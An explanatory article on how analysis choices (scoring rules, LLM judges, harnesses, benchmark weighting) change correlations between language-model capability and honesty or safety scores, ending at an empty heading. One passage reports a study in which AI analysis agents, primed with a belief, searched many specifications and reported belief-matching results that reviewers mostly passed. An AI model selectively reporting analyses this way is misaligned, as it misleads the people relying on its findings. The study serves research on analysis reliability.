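# Correlations across language models: how analysis choices change the result

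## What a correlation across models is, and why it depends on the analyst

A large language model is a program that generates text, and a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score such programs. After scoring many models on several benchmarks, researchers can check whether the models that do well on one also do well on another. For example, models that solve more mathematics problems might also tell fewer lies. Researchers usually summarise the answer as a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1. A cross-model correlation is one in which each data point is a language model. AI safety researchers use such correlations as evidence about whether models become more honest as they become more capable, and whether a new safety benchmark measures anything that older tests missed.

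Before computing a correlation across models, the analyst has to decide how to score the answers, which benchmarks to merge, which models to include and what to adjust for. These decisions can change the size of the coefficient and sometimes its sign.

### From a table to one number

An analyst starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. In this small one the scores are invented and run from 0 to 100:

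| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Mean of the two | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 45 | 40 | 55 |
| B | 62 | 38 | 50 | 70 |
| C | 50 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| D | 75 | 65 | 70 | 65 |
| E | 82 | 78 | 80 | 80 |

The model panel is the set of models in the analysis, here A to E. To relate two traits, the analyst needs one number per model for each trait, called a dimension score. This table has only one honesty benchmark, so the analyst can use its score unchanged. It has two benchmarks for general ability, which the analyst has averaged into a capability score, meaning the dimension score for general ability. The analyst then computes one correlation from the five pairs of scores. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used the same method with twelve capability benchmarks and a weighted sum instead of a plain average.

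Pearson's coefficient, *r*, measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line:

$$ r = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2 \cdot \sum_i b_i^2}} $$

Here *a* is a model's capability score minus the panel's average capability, and *b* is its honesty score minus the panel's average honesty. The analyst multiplies *a* by *b* for each model. The product is positive if the model is above both averages or below both, and negative if it is above one and below the other. Dividing the sum of these products by the denominator keeps *r* between −1 and 1. In the table the products add up to 450, so *r* = 450/√(1000 × 570), or about 0.60.

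Spearman's coefficient, *ρ*, is Pearson's formula applied to ranks. By capability the five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and by honesty they rank 2, 4, 1, 3, 5. When no two models tie, a shortcut gives the same result from the rank differences *d* and the number of models *n*:

$$ \rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} $$

The squared differences sum to 10, so *ρ* = 1 − 60/120 = 0.50. When models tie, each receives the average of the ranks they occupy, and the shortcut formula no longer holds. *Evaluation of Gene Association Methods for Coexpression Network Construction* makes this point for genetic data.

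The two coefficients differ because Spearman's ignores the distances between values. Rudvik and Månsson (2018), in *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity*, simulated a curve that always rises but bends, and got a Spearman correlation of 1 and a Pearson correlation of 0.78. They also note that one or two odd measurements can shift Pearson's coefficient severely. Medical researchers have long disagreed about which of two indices of insulin sensitivity correlates better with the reference method. Both indices are computed from the same two blood values, and each is a one-to-one transformation of the other, so their Spearman correlations with the reference method are identical except for the sign. Similarly, an analyst who replaces benchmark accuracy with the logarithm of the error rate will change the Pearson correlation but only flip the sign of the Spearman correlation.

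In the invented table, the analyst's other decisions change the correlation a lot, even though no honesty score changes. If the analyst uses knowledge alone as the capability score, the Spearman correlation with honesty rises from 0.50 to 0.80. With mathematics alone, it is 0.10. If the analyst uses the average but leaves out model E, it is exactly 0.

### An example with 27 models

Five models are enough to illustrate the arithmetic but too few to draw conclusions from. The running example from here on is an invented one in which an analyst scores 27 models and finds a Pearson correlation of *r* = 0.50 between capability and honesty.

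How precisely do 27 models pin down a correlation? The sampling distribution of *r* is lopsided, so statisticians first apply a transformation that R. A. Fisher introduced and that makes the distribution roughly normal:

$$ z = \operatorname{artanh}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} $$

The transformed value has a variance of about 1/(*n* − 3), according to SAS's manual page *The CORR Procedure*. For the running example, *z* = 0.549 and the standard error is 1/√24 = 0.204. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of *z*, from 0.149 to 0.949. Transforming the two ends back with the hyperbolic tangent gives an interval for the correlation of about 0.15 to 0.74. This interval extends further below the estimate of 0.50 than above it because the back-transformation compresses the upper half more than the lower half (SAS, 2017). For robust coefficients, which give outliers less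 weight, *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* recommends a slightly larger variance, (1 + 0.5*r*²)/(*n* − 3). With that variance, the interval for an estimate of 0.50 would be 0.12 to 0.75.

So the data fit a weak link between capability and honesty about as well as a strong one. They don't fit no link very well. If the true correlation were zero, the probability of observing one at least this far from zero (the p-value) would be about 0.008.

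Both figures depend on assumptions. Lane's *Confidence interval on Pearson's Correlation (3 of 3)* lists two, that the observations are independent of one another and that the researcher drew them at random. Nobody draws language models at random. Many also belong to the same family, meaning that they share a developer, a base model or a training recipe, and 27 models from a handful of families provide less information than 27 unrelated ones. A third assumption, which is easier to overlook, is that the same fixed analysis would be applied to every panel of models. If the analyst chose the details after seeing the results, the 95% no longer has its usual meaning.

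### What the analyst has to decide

The question comes before everything else, because people use a single cross-model correlation to settle three quite different ones.

The question a correlation comes closest to settling on its own is whether a benchmark duplicates existing capability tests. At *r* = 0.50, a linear fit to the capability scores accounts for 25% of the variance in honesty scores. The other 75% may reflect honesty or noise, and Ren, Basart and colleagues caution that a low correlation reveals little about a benchmark's quality. Rudvik and Månsson advise against relying on a high correlation to decide whether a cheap measure can replace an expensive one, because the coefficient grows with the spread of the subjects, and the cheap measure may still give values that are too low at one end of the scale and too high at the other.

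A forecast of whether the trait will change as models improve concerns models outside the panel, most of which do not exist yet. The forecast can be accurate even if capability does not cause the trait, but only if the pattern persists. The pattern could break if developers began to train for honesty directly.

One question is whether capability causes the trait, that is, whether making a given model more capable, with nothing else changed, would make it more honest. A developer with money for capability research may also have money for honesty training, which could produce *r* = 0.50 even if capability had no effect on honesty. The wording in published papers often shifts from one question to another. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports a correlation across 27 models and then states that more training compute "does not lead to more honest models",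 which reads as a causal claim.

With the question settled, five decisions remain:

- The scoring rule turns a model's answers on one benchmark into a number. If a model dodges a question instead of lying, the analyst can count that as honest, count it as dishonest or leave it out. Prompts, software and the company that hosts the model move scores too, as the research organisation Epoch AI has documented.
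- The combination of benchmarks fixes what "capability" or "honesty" means in the analysis, as the jump from 0.10 to 0.80 in the small table showed.
- The panel may include small models or only the strongest ones, and one version per family or all of them.
- Control variables are things such as release date that the analyst holds fixed statistically while comparing the two traits.
- The coefficient may be Pearson's or Spearman's.

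A specification is one complete set of such choices. Three scoring rules, four combinations of benchmarks, three panels, three sets of controls and two coefficients make 216 specifications, each with its own estimate. An analyst might defend many of them to a reviewer, and the freedom to choose among defensible specifications is called analytic flexibility.

### Why flexibility misleads honest analysts

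Psychologists encountered this problem well before anyone correlated language models. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, coined the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the open decisions in collecting and analysing data. To show what these decisions allow, they ran a real experiment in which 20 students heard either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece. The students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, according to their birth dates (p = 0.040). The write-up contained no false statements, but it omitted a third song, the participants who heard it, several other variables, and the fact that the researchers had checked the results after roughly every ten participants. It also omitted that the p-value was 0.33 without controlling for the father's age.

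Simmons and colleagues then simulated 15,000 samples of pure noise and counted how often a researcher with some freedom would find at least one result with p below 0.05. The nominal rate is 5%. The rates in the table come from simulated experiments that compared groups of people, and the middle column gives a rough counterpart for a cross-model study.

| Freedom in the simulation | Counterpart across models | False-positive rate |
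|---|---|---|
| Two outcome measures, or their average | Two honesty benchmarks, or their average | 9.5% |
| Ten more observations per group if the first test fails | Adding newly released models | 7.7% |
| With or without a control variable or its interaction | With or without release date | 11.7% |
| Keeping or dropping one of three conditions | Keeping or dropping one of three model families | 12.6% |
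| All four together | All four together | 60.7% |

If there is no effect, a test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of avoiding a false positive. The chance that twenty independent tests all avoid one is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. Specifications that reuse the same panel are not independent, so the chance of at least one false positive among twenty of them is usually lower. In the first row of the table, three tests on overlapping measures give a rate of 9.5%, while three independent tests would have given 14.3%.

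None of this takes bad intent. Simmons and colleagues put it down to ambiguity about the best analysis, together with the researcher's wish to find something. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, go a step further and argue that a researcher can have the problem after running only one analysis. They write *y* for the data, *T* for a test and *φ* for the bundle of choices behind it, and they distinguish four procedures:

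- *T*(*y*): the researcher runs the only test there is.
- *T*(*y*; *φ*): the researcher picks one test out of many before seeing the data.
- *T*(*y*; *φ*(*y*)): the researcher runs one test, but would have run a different one on different data.
- *T*(*y*; *φ*best(*y*)): the researcher runs many tests and reports the best.

Critics who suspect a result often seem to allege the last of these, and researchers defend themselves by saying that they ran only one test. Gelman and Loken think that most of these researchers are telling the truth and are doing *T*(*y*; *φ*(*y*)). In the running example, the analyst notices that four small models have erratic honesty scores because they cannot follow the answer format, and sensibly drops them. If those models had fallen on the trend line, the analyst might never have looked at their answers, and would have kept them. One of Gelman and Loken's examples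 is a study of men's arm circumference and their views on redistribution. The study removed two unreliable questions from a scale for the American participants, and the effect of interest then became significant. A cross-model analyst does much the same when dropping an honesty benchmark that agrees poorly with the others.

Gelman and Loken still object when researchers had their hypothesis in advance, as researchers often say they did, because one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones. A correlation across all models, among chat models only, or after adjusting for release date would each seem to confirm that "more capable models are more honest." Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, concludes that listing every analysis the researchers ran is not enough, because a valid p-value also depends on the analyses they would have run on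 other data. The most direct way to know those is to fix the analysis beforehand.

Gelman and Loken say that this would be a minor problem if real differences were large, samples were large and measurements were precise. A panel of 27 models with an interval from 0.15 to 0.74 falls far short of those conditions.

Outsiders rarely see the analyses that human researchers try but don't report. AI agents that analyse data leave logs, which Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) used in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* to study how agents reach their results. They gave agents the same data and question, described a prior belief to each in a short paragraph, and asked for a rigorous analysis. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported one. On whether immigration lowers support for the welfare state, agents with opposite beliefs reported opposite answers, and the gap between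 them was 72% as large as the gap among 42 human research teams. The two groups had nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as each agent chose what to try next, and diverged further when it chose what to report. A smaller gap appeared even in scrambled data with no real link.

These agents searched through many specifications, so they are closer to *T*(*y*; *φ*best(*y*)) than to the single analysis that worries Gelman and Loken. More troublingly, an AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the 160 final analyses, and most of the human experts on each panel cleared 31 of the 40 they reviewed. A reader who sees only the finished analysis may therefore have nothing to object to. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so the same technique could also produce the whole range of defensible estimates. Researchers call this range a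 specification curve when they sort the estimates by size and show the choices behind each.

*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Gavin Leech and colleagues, 2024) catalogues more than forty practices that fall short of fraud but can undermine a reported result. Most concern the evaluation of language models on public benchmarks, and they include letting test questions leak into training, picking favourable baselines or settings, and misreporting what was done. The catalogue also covers decisions that keep other researchers from reproducing the work. It gives examples where possible but does not measure how common any practice is, so it cannot be used to work out what share of published cross-model correlations is affected.

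## Scoring a single benchmark

Every later step of a cross-model analysis works on the scores, so the scoring rule comes first.

### Two measures of calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues measured calibration on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that spans many subjects, and correlated it with accuracy across chat models. The correlation was 0.955 when they used the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, and 0.201 when they used another, the root-mean-square calibration error (the paper reports these as 95.5% and 20.1%). The choice of measure can therefore make calibration look either almost identical to accuracy or nearly separate from it.

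The Brier score is the average squared distance between the probabilities that a model gives to the *K* possible answers and the truth, which is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the rest:

$$ \text{Brier} = \mathbb{E}_X\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(P(\hat{Y}=k \mid X) - \mathbf{1}[Y=k]\right)^2\right] $$

Here *X* is the question, *Y* the correct answer and *Ŷ* the model's answer. The calibration error (RMSCE) compares each level of confidence *c* with the share of answers at that level that are correct:

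$$ \text{RMSCE} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_C\left[\left(P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid C=c) - c\right)^2\right]} $$

Lower is better for both, but Ren and colleagues orient their measures so that higher means safer. A positive correlation therefore means that more accurate models look better calibrated.

A little algebra shows why the two disagree. Suppose a model gives an answer with confidence *c* and is right with probability *p*. Looking only at the answer it chose, the expected squared error is

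$$ p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (p-c)^2 + p(1-p) $$

The first term on the right is the calibration term, and its average over all answers is the square of the RMSCE. The second is the refinement term, which shrinks as the model approaches 100% accuracy, however badly it states its confidence. Two invented models show the effect:

| Model | Share right | Stated confidence | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score | RMSCE |
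|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |

Model A has the better Brier score, but model B has the lower calibration error. Model A's Brier score would be as bad as B's only if its stated confidence fell to about 51% while it was still right 90% of the time. When models differ this much in accuracy, the refinement term far outweighs the calibration term.

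Ren and colleagues found the same split in base models, which have had no chat training (98.6% against 2.5%), and in image classifiers (98.5% against 15.2%). The evidence is firmer for the Brier score than for the calibration error. With 26 chat models, Fisher's method gives a rough interval of 0.90 to 0.98 for the Brier score's correlation and −0.20 to 0.55 for the calibration error's, so a moderate link between accuracy and calibration error remains possible.

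They recommend the calibration error for comparing models. The Brier score can still work for comparing calibration methods on a single model, because accuracy then barely changes. The calibration error, though, doesn't measure how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which many people would call knowing one's limits. Model B gets a perfect 0 by stating 60% every time, which doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. Suppose it were instead right on 95% of one half of the questions and 25% of the other half, and stated those confidences. Its accuracy would still be 60% and its calibration error still 0, but its refinement term would fall from 0.24 to about 0.12.

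### Two halves of a bias benchmark

BBQ is a question-answering benchmark that covers nine categories of social bias and has an ambiguous and a disambiguated split. In an invented example, an older and a younger colleague join a video call, and the question is which of them struggles with computers. The ambiguous version gives no further information, so the right answer is "unknown", and a model that names the older colleague is relying on a stereotype. The disambiguated version adds that the younger colleague had to ask how to share a screen. The right answer is then the younger colleague, and finding it mostly requires reading comprehension.

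In Ren and colleagues' data, capability correlated −37.3% with scores on BBQ's ambiguous split and +76.8% with scores on its disambiguated split. A developer could cite the positive correlation as evidence that more capable models are less biased, while a critic could use the negative one to argue that they are more biased. The rough interval for the ambiguous split runs from −0.66 to 0.02, so it is better evidence against a strong positive correlation than for a negative one. The correlation for the disambiguated split is clearly positive (0.54 to 0.89) but is weak evidence about bias. BBQ's creators presented the disambiguated questions as a contrast to the ambiguous ones, and Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting them as a safety metric.

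Some evaluations score the two kinds of question together. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on 800 BBQ questions, balanced between the two kinds, and scored the answers against the answer key. A model that always picked "unknown" would get about half of these questions right.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

Models sometimes decline to answer, and the analyst has to decide what that is worth. Five invented models each receive 100 questions that tempt them to lie:

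| Model | Capability | Truthful | Lies | Declines | Score if declining counts as honest | Score if it counts as not honest | Score if the analyst drops declined questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 40 | 65 | 30 | 5 | 70 | 65 | 68.4 |
| G | 50 | 62 | 28 | 10 | 72 | 62 | 68.9 |
| H | 60 | 54 | 26 | 20 | 74 | 54 | 67.5 |
| I | 70 | 56 | 24 | 20 | 76 | 56 | 70.0 |
| J | 80 | 48 | 22 | 30 | 78 | 48 | 68.6 |
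| **Spearman correlation with capability** | | | | | **1.00** | **−0.90** | **0.30** |

The more capable models lie less, but they also decline to answer more often, so they tell the truth less often. The correlation between capability and honesty is therefore perfect if honesty means not lying, but strongly negative if it means telling the truth when asked. Dropping the declined questions scores each model only on the questions it answered, so the models are no longer compared on the same test. Evasive answers in the MASK honesty benchmark raise the same problem.

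The analyst also needs a way to recognise a refusal. Gringras used a language model for this on two over-refusal benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench, and compared it with a simpler program that looks for typical refusal phrases. Using the simpler program would have created, reversed or overstated four of his five exploratory findings.

Sometimes the model answers but the scoring software can't find the answer in the text. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the same saved answers scored from 54.59% to 90.37% under three extraction rules. If small models break the answer format more often than large ones, counting unreadable answers as wrong lowers the small models' scores on every benchmark, which by itself produces a positive correlation between capability and honesty scores.

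Gringras counted unreadable multiple-choice answers as wrong, and the direction of one of his results depends on that choice. He compared plain questioning with ReAct, a set-up in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. ReAct raised the share of unreadable answers from Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 1.0% to 3.4%. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, its effect on Gemini's safety score was −1.6 percentage points in an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps the failures, and +0.6 in a per-protocol analysis, which in clinical trials leaves out cases that departed from the protocol. Gemini's share of unreadable answers also varied by hosting company, from 0.6% through Google's own services to 3.0% through OpenRouter, which capped the length of answers.

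### Automated judges

Free-text answers have no letter to extract, so researchers often have a second language model grade them. If a model's true share of correct answers is *θ*, the share that the judge accepts is

$$ p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0) $$

where *q*₁ is the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer and *q*₀ the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates the resulting bias with a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. A model with a true score of 20% would then get 42%, and one with a true score of 90% would get 84%.

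Both scores are wrong, but this hardly affects a correlation if *q*₁ and *q*₀ are the same for every model and the judge accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones. Under those conditions, *p* is an increasing linear function of *θ*, so neither Pearson's nor Spearman's coefficient changes, apart from some added noise.

Scoring errors distort correlations when they differ between models. Suppose every model in a panel lies on 30% of questions, and the judge catches all of the weakest model's lies but only half of the strongest model's, with the others in between. Measured honesty will then rise from 70% to 85% across the panel, and the analyst will find a near-perfect correlation between honesty and capability even though the models are equally honest.

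Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compares two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Gemma's true lead was 4.8 points. One LLM judge scored it 12.7 points behind and another 11.5 points behind, because both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Correcting the scores with error rates from only one of the models increased the error, giving estimates of −33.0 and −21.8 points. A correction that used human labels for each model separately put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 13 to 15 points.

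Judge errors can also depend on how accurate the model is relative to the judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used one model's answers as the answer key for others. The judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it shares many of their mistakes and marks those as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marks their right answers as wrong on questions it got wrong itself. Both errors make the models' scores closer together. Some judges also inflated the scores of models from their own provider especially, which can change the order of models as well as the distances between them.

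In a small preregistered study, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges grade the same 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where users see two anonymous answers and vote for one. They ranked nine systems by each judge's verdicts and compared each ranking with the one based on users' votes. The Spearman correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.97, depending on the judge.

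These figures limit what a change of judge could do to a correlation with capability. If the correlation is *a* with human scores, and a judge's scores correlate *b* with the human ones, then the correlation with the judge's scores must lie between

$$ ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} $$

For the running example, with *a* = 0.50, the limits would be:

| Judge | *b*, agreement with the voters' ranking | Possible correlation with capability |
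|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.97 | 0.26 to 0.70 |
| Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | 0.78 | −0.15 to 0.93 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.22 | −0.74 to 0.95 |

These are the extremes, and a typical change would be smaller. Still, even two rules that agree at 0.78 can give correlations with opposite signs. The formula works for any pair of scoring rules. Han and Kim warn that agreeing with voters is not the same as being correct. The cheap judges in the first row agreed with voters more closely than the larger ones in the second, and a majority vote of all five judges did not beat the best single judge.

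### Prompts, harnesses and scaffolds

A harness is the software that gives a model the benchmark questions and extracts its answers. For multiple-choice questions, it may have the model write an answer, or it may take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) ran 12 open-weight models on 3,679 questions under 26 harness configurations that evaluators use. One model, gemma4-31b, scored between 31% and 89% depending on the configuration. Four models came first under at least one configuration, but two of them did so only once, one by a single question and the other by three. The choice between written answers and probabilities mattered more than the wording of the prompt or the order of the options.

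As with judges, a harness that lowers every model's score by ten points doesn't change the correlation. In Parupudi's results, however, the drop varied by model family. Each of the four Gemma models fell to between 28% and 31% in its worst configuration, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while no Llama model fell below 39%. Changing the harness could therefore change the correlation considerably in a panel with many Gemma models. Some low scores are caused by scoring errors. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Qwen3-14B scored 75% to 77% on MMLU in three set-ups and 21% in a fourth, where the software looked for the answer letter in the wrong place. A score of 21% might not look suspicious in a panel that includes weak models.

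Safety benchmarks have the same problem. Gringras gave five models matched questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The open-ended form raised the share of non-sycophantic answers, those that do not simply side with the user, from 33.7% to 53.3%, and lowered MMLU scores from 85.4% to 76.2%. It also changed which model scored best on sycophancy, from GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6. A judge scored the open-ended answers and a program scored the multiple-choice ones, so the differences reflect both the format and the scoring.

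For tasks that take many steps, evaluators wrap the model in a scaffold, which supplies tools and instructions and may split up the work. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how closely model rankings match across scaffolds, where 1 is full agreement. The estimate is 0.85 for the benchmark CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 for OnlineMind2Web, though the second value could plausibly be anywhere from near 0 to 0.58. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports that, in a test of compliance with banking rules, one model came first of four under one scaffold and last under another. The models' uncertainty intervals overlapped, so the exact order means little. Gringras found a clearer reversal. A scaffold that breaks each question into sub-questions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score for resisting sycophancy by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

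Some settings matter less. Epoch AI varied the prompt and the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. Scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference within the noise for so few questions. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), Asad Aali and colleagues compared five prompting methods and found that rankings changed on five of seven benchmarks.

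The hosting company can distort a model's score more than the prompt can. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports, from Epoch AI's chart, that the same open model, GLM-4.6, scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond through some hosts and below 40% through others. Part of the gap came from failed requests, which Epoch AI deliberately scored as wrong answers in this test. Epoch AI also found that hosts served newer models noticeably worse than established ones. Newer models tend to be more capable, so leaving such failures in the data mainly lowers the scores of the more capable models in the panel and weakens the correlation with capability.

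### Ceilings

When nearly every model gets nearly every question right, the remaining differences are largely luck. Gringras's models averaged 94% on BBQ in multiple-choice form and 99% in open-ended form, which leaves little variation between models to correlate with anything else.

The size of the loss depends on how the true spread between models, *σ*, compares with the random error in each score, *e*:

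$$ r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + e^2}} $$

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and the true correlation is 0.50. If the models' true scores average about 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the random error is about 1.8 points and the expected correlation is 0.49. If they average about 99% with a standard deviation of half a point, the error is about 0.45 points, nearly as large as the spread, and the expected correlation falls to 0.37.

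A ceiling can also affect only the most capable models in the panel. The correlation may then look strong across all models but vanish among those at the top. This happens because the benchmark has too few hard questions to separate these models, but it could easily be mistaken for evidence that the trait stops improving with capability.

### Choosing a rule

The safest order is to write down the trait in a sentence before looking at any scores, and then to ask what else could produce a good score. For the rules above, the answers are fairly embarrassing:

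| Scoring rule | How to score well without the trait |
|---|---|
| Brier score, as a measure of calibration | Be more accurate |
| Calibration error | State average accuracy as the confidence on every question |
| Accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions | Always answer "unknown" |
| Accuracy on disambiguated BBQ questions | Read carefully |
| Honesty, with declining counted as honest | Decline everything |
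| Correct handling of the XSTest and OR-Bench prompts | Never refuse |

The last row is the least obvious. Gringras's version of this test has 375 prompts that a model should answer and 125 that it should refuse, so a model that never refuses scores 75%. An analyst can find such problems with little effort by running a few dummy responders, such as one that always refuses, through the scoring code. The remedy is often to report two numbers, such as separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts, which reveal both a model that refuses everything and one that refuses nothing.

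When a judge scores the answers, the analyst should have people label some answers from each model, including the weakest and the strongest, and compare the judge's error rates across models. Fiedler recommends reporting these rates for every model and weakening the claim when they differ. Reading some answers next to their scores also helps. Gringras did this and discovered that a faulty text pattern had produced a spurious 48-point gap.

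Whether to average over scaffolds depends on the claim. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends testing several scaffolds for claims about the model itself, and treating the scaffold as part of the system for claims about a product.

An analyst should not choose a scoring rule based on how the scores correlate with capability. Ren and colleagues want safety benchmarks that are designed to be decorrelated from capability, and they cite calibration error as an example. That may be a sensible goal for someone building a benchmark. But an analyst who picks a rule because it gives a low correlation can't then present that correlation as a finding about the trait.

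## Combining benchmarks into one dimension

When several benchmarks measure a trait, its dimension score is usually a weighted sum of their scores. The weights affect the strength of the trait's correlation with capability, and sometimes its sign.

### How weights change a correlation

Suppose an analyst combines two benchmarks into a safety score. The first measures how often a model refuses harmful requests. The second measures how often it avoids over-refusal (refusing harmless requests that look harmful). In an invented panel of models, the first benchmark correlates −0.3 with capability and the second correlates +0.4. The two benchmarks correlate −0.7 with each other because cautious models tend to refuse both kinds of request.

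If the analyst first standardises every benchmark to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between capability and the weighted sum *S* is

$$ r_S = \frac{\sum_j w_j r_j}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j r_{ij}}} $$

Here *w*ⱼ is the weight of benchmark *j*, *r*ⱼ its correlation with capability, and *r*ᵢⱼ the correlation between benchmarks *i* and *j*, which is 1 when *i* and *j* are the same. With a weight of *w* on refusal and 1 − *w* on avoidance of over-refusal, this becomes

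$$ r_S = \frac{-0.3w + 0.4(1-w)}{\sqrt{w^2 + (1-w)^2 - 1.4w(1-w)}} $$

| Weight on refusal | Numerator | Denominator | Correlation of the safety score with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.675 | −0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.387 | +0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.675 | +0.39 |

An analyst who gives harmful requests four times as much weight as over-refusal would report that safety falls with capability, while one who reverses those weights would report that it rises. With 27 models, only the second result would be statistically significant, and only barely. The correlation is zero at a weight of about 0.57.

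The denominator is always positive, so the combined correlation's sign depends only on the numerator, a weighted sum of the separate correlations. If every benchmark correlates positively with capability, no set of positive weights can make the combined correlation negative. Checking the separate signs is therefore useful before debating the weights.

Equal weights create another problem in this example, because the two benchmarks largely cancel each other out. Their average has only 15% of the variance of either one. If random error makes up 5% of the variance in each benchmark, it makes up about 17% of the variance in the average.

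### Averages and principal components

The simplest way to combine benchmarks is to average their standardised scores. For each benchmark, the analyst subtracts the panel's mean from each model's score and divides by the panel's standard deviation, then averages the results for each model. Each of the *b* benchmarks gets a weight of 1/*b*, so the analyst's choice of benchmarks determines how much each subject counts. For example, combining three mathematics benchmarks with one reading benchmark gives mathematics three-quarters of the weight.

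Without standardising, the benchmark with the widest spread has the most influence. If mathematics scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and knowledge scores one of 5, mathematics counts four times as much in a plain average. But standardising gives a benchmark near its ceiling, where luck explains most of the differences, as much weight as one that separates the models well.

Principal component analysis chooses the weights from the data. After standardising, the analyst computes the table of correlations between benchmarks, *R*, and looks for the weights **v** that give the weighted sum the largest possible variance, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1:

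$$ \mathbf{v}_1 = \arg\max_{\|\mathbf{v}\|=1} \mathbf{v}^\top R\,\mathbf{v}, \qquad \text{score}_m = \sum_j v_{1j}\,x_{mj} $$

The first principal component is a weighted sum of a model's standardised benchmark scores. Its variance divided by the number of benchmarks is the share of the total variance it explains. Benchmarks that correlate strongly with many others get the largest weights, and adding a benchmark changes all the weights.

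When all benchmarks correlate equally with one another, at *r̄*, the weights are equal and the first component explains

$$ \frac{1+(b-1)\,\bar{r}}{b} $$

of the variance. A high share therefore tells the reader little beyond the fact that the benchmarks correlate highly on average.

Principal components also have no inherent direction. Reversing the sign of every weight gives an equally good solution, so the analyst has to decide which end counts as high. Some weights can also be negative. In the two-benchmark example, the first component is refusal minus avoidance of over-refusal. It explains 85% of the variance and correlates −0.38 with capability. It is a good measure of strictness, but calling it "safety" would be misleading because a model that refused everything would get the top score. The equal-weight average is the second component, which explains the other 15%.

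### Factor analysis

Principal component analysis summarises all the variance in the scores, including noise. Factor analysis tries to explain only what the benchmarks share. With one factor *F*, the model for benchmark *j* is

$$ x_j = \lambda_j F + e_j $$

where the loading *λ*ⱼ is the strength of the benchmark's link to the factor, and *e*ⱼ is everything peculiar to that benchmark. If the model is right, benchmarks *i* and *j* should correlate at *λ*ᵢ*λ*ⱼ. Software finds the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations, and the analyst can then check how far off they are. An average offers no such check.

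With several factors, each benchmark has a loading on each one. The analyst can rotate the factors, which changes which benchmarks define each factor but leaves the fit unchanged. To score each model, the analyst estimates its value on each factor from its benchmark results, giving more weight to benchmarks with high loadings and little variance that the factors don't explain.

Near-duplicate benchmarks can dominate a combined score. Suppose knowledge, reading and mathematics benchmarks all correlate 0.5 with one another, and an analyst adds a second mathematics benchmark that correlates 0.9 with the first and 0.5 with the other two.

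| Construction | Weight on mathematics before | Weight on mathematics after |
|---|---|---|
| Average of standardised scores | 33% | 50% |
| First principal component | 33% | 55% |
| Single factor | 33% | 78% |

The single factor has to account for a correlation of 0.9, so it becomes a mathematics factor, with loadings of about 0.92 on the two mathematics benchmarks and 0.60 on the others. The 78% comes from a common method, which fits the model by minimum residuals and scores it by regression, and other variants would give a different figure. A second factor would have accounted for the duplication, but an analyst who wanted one number from the start might never fit it.

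### Item response theory

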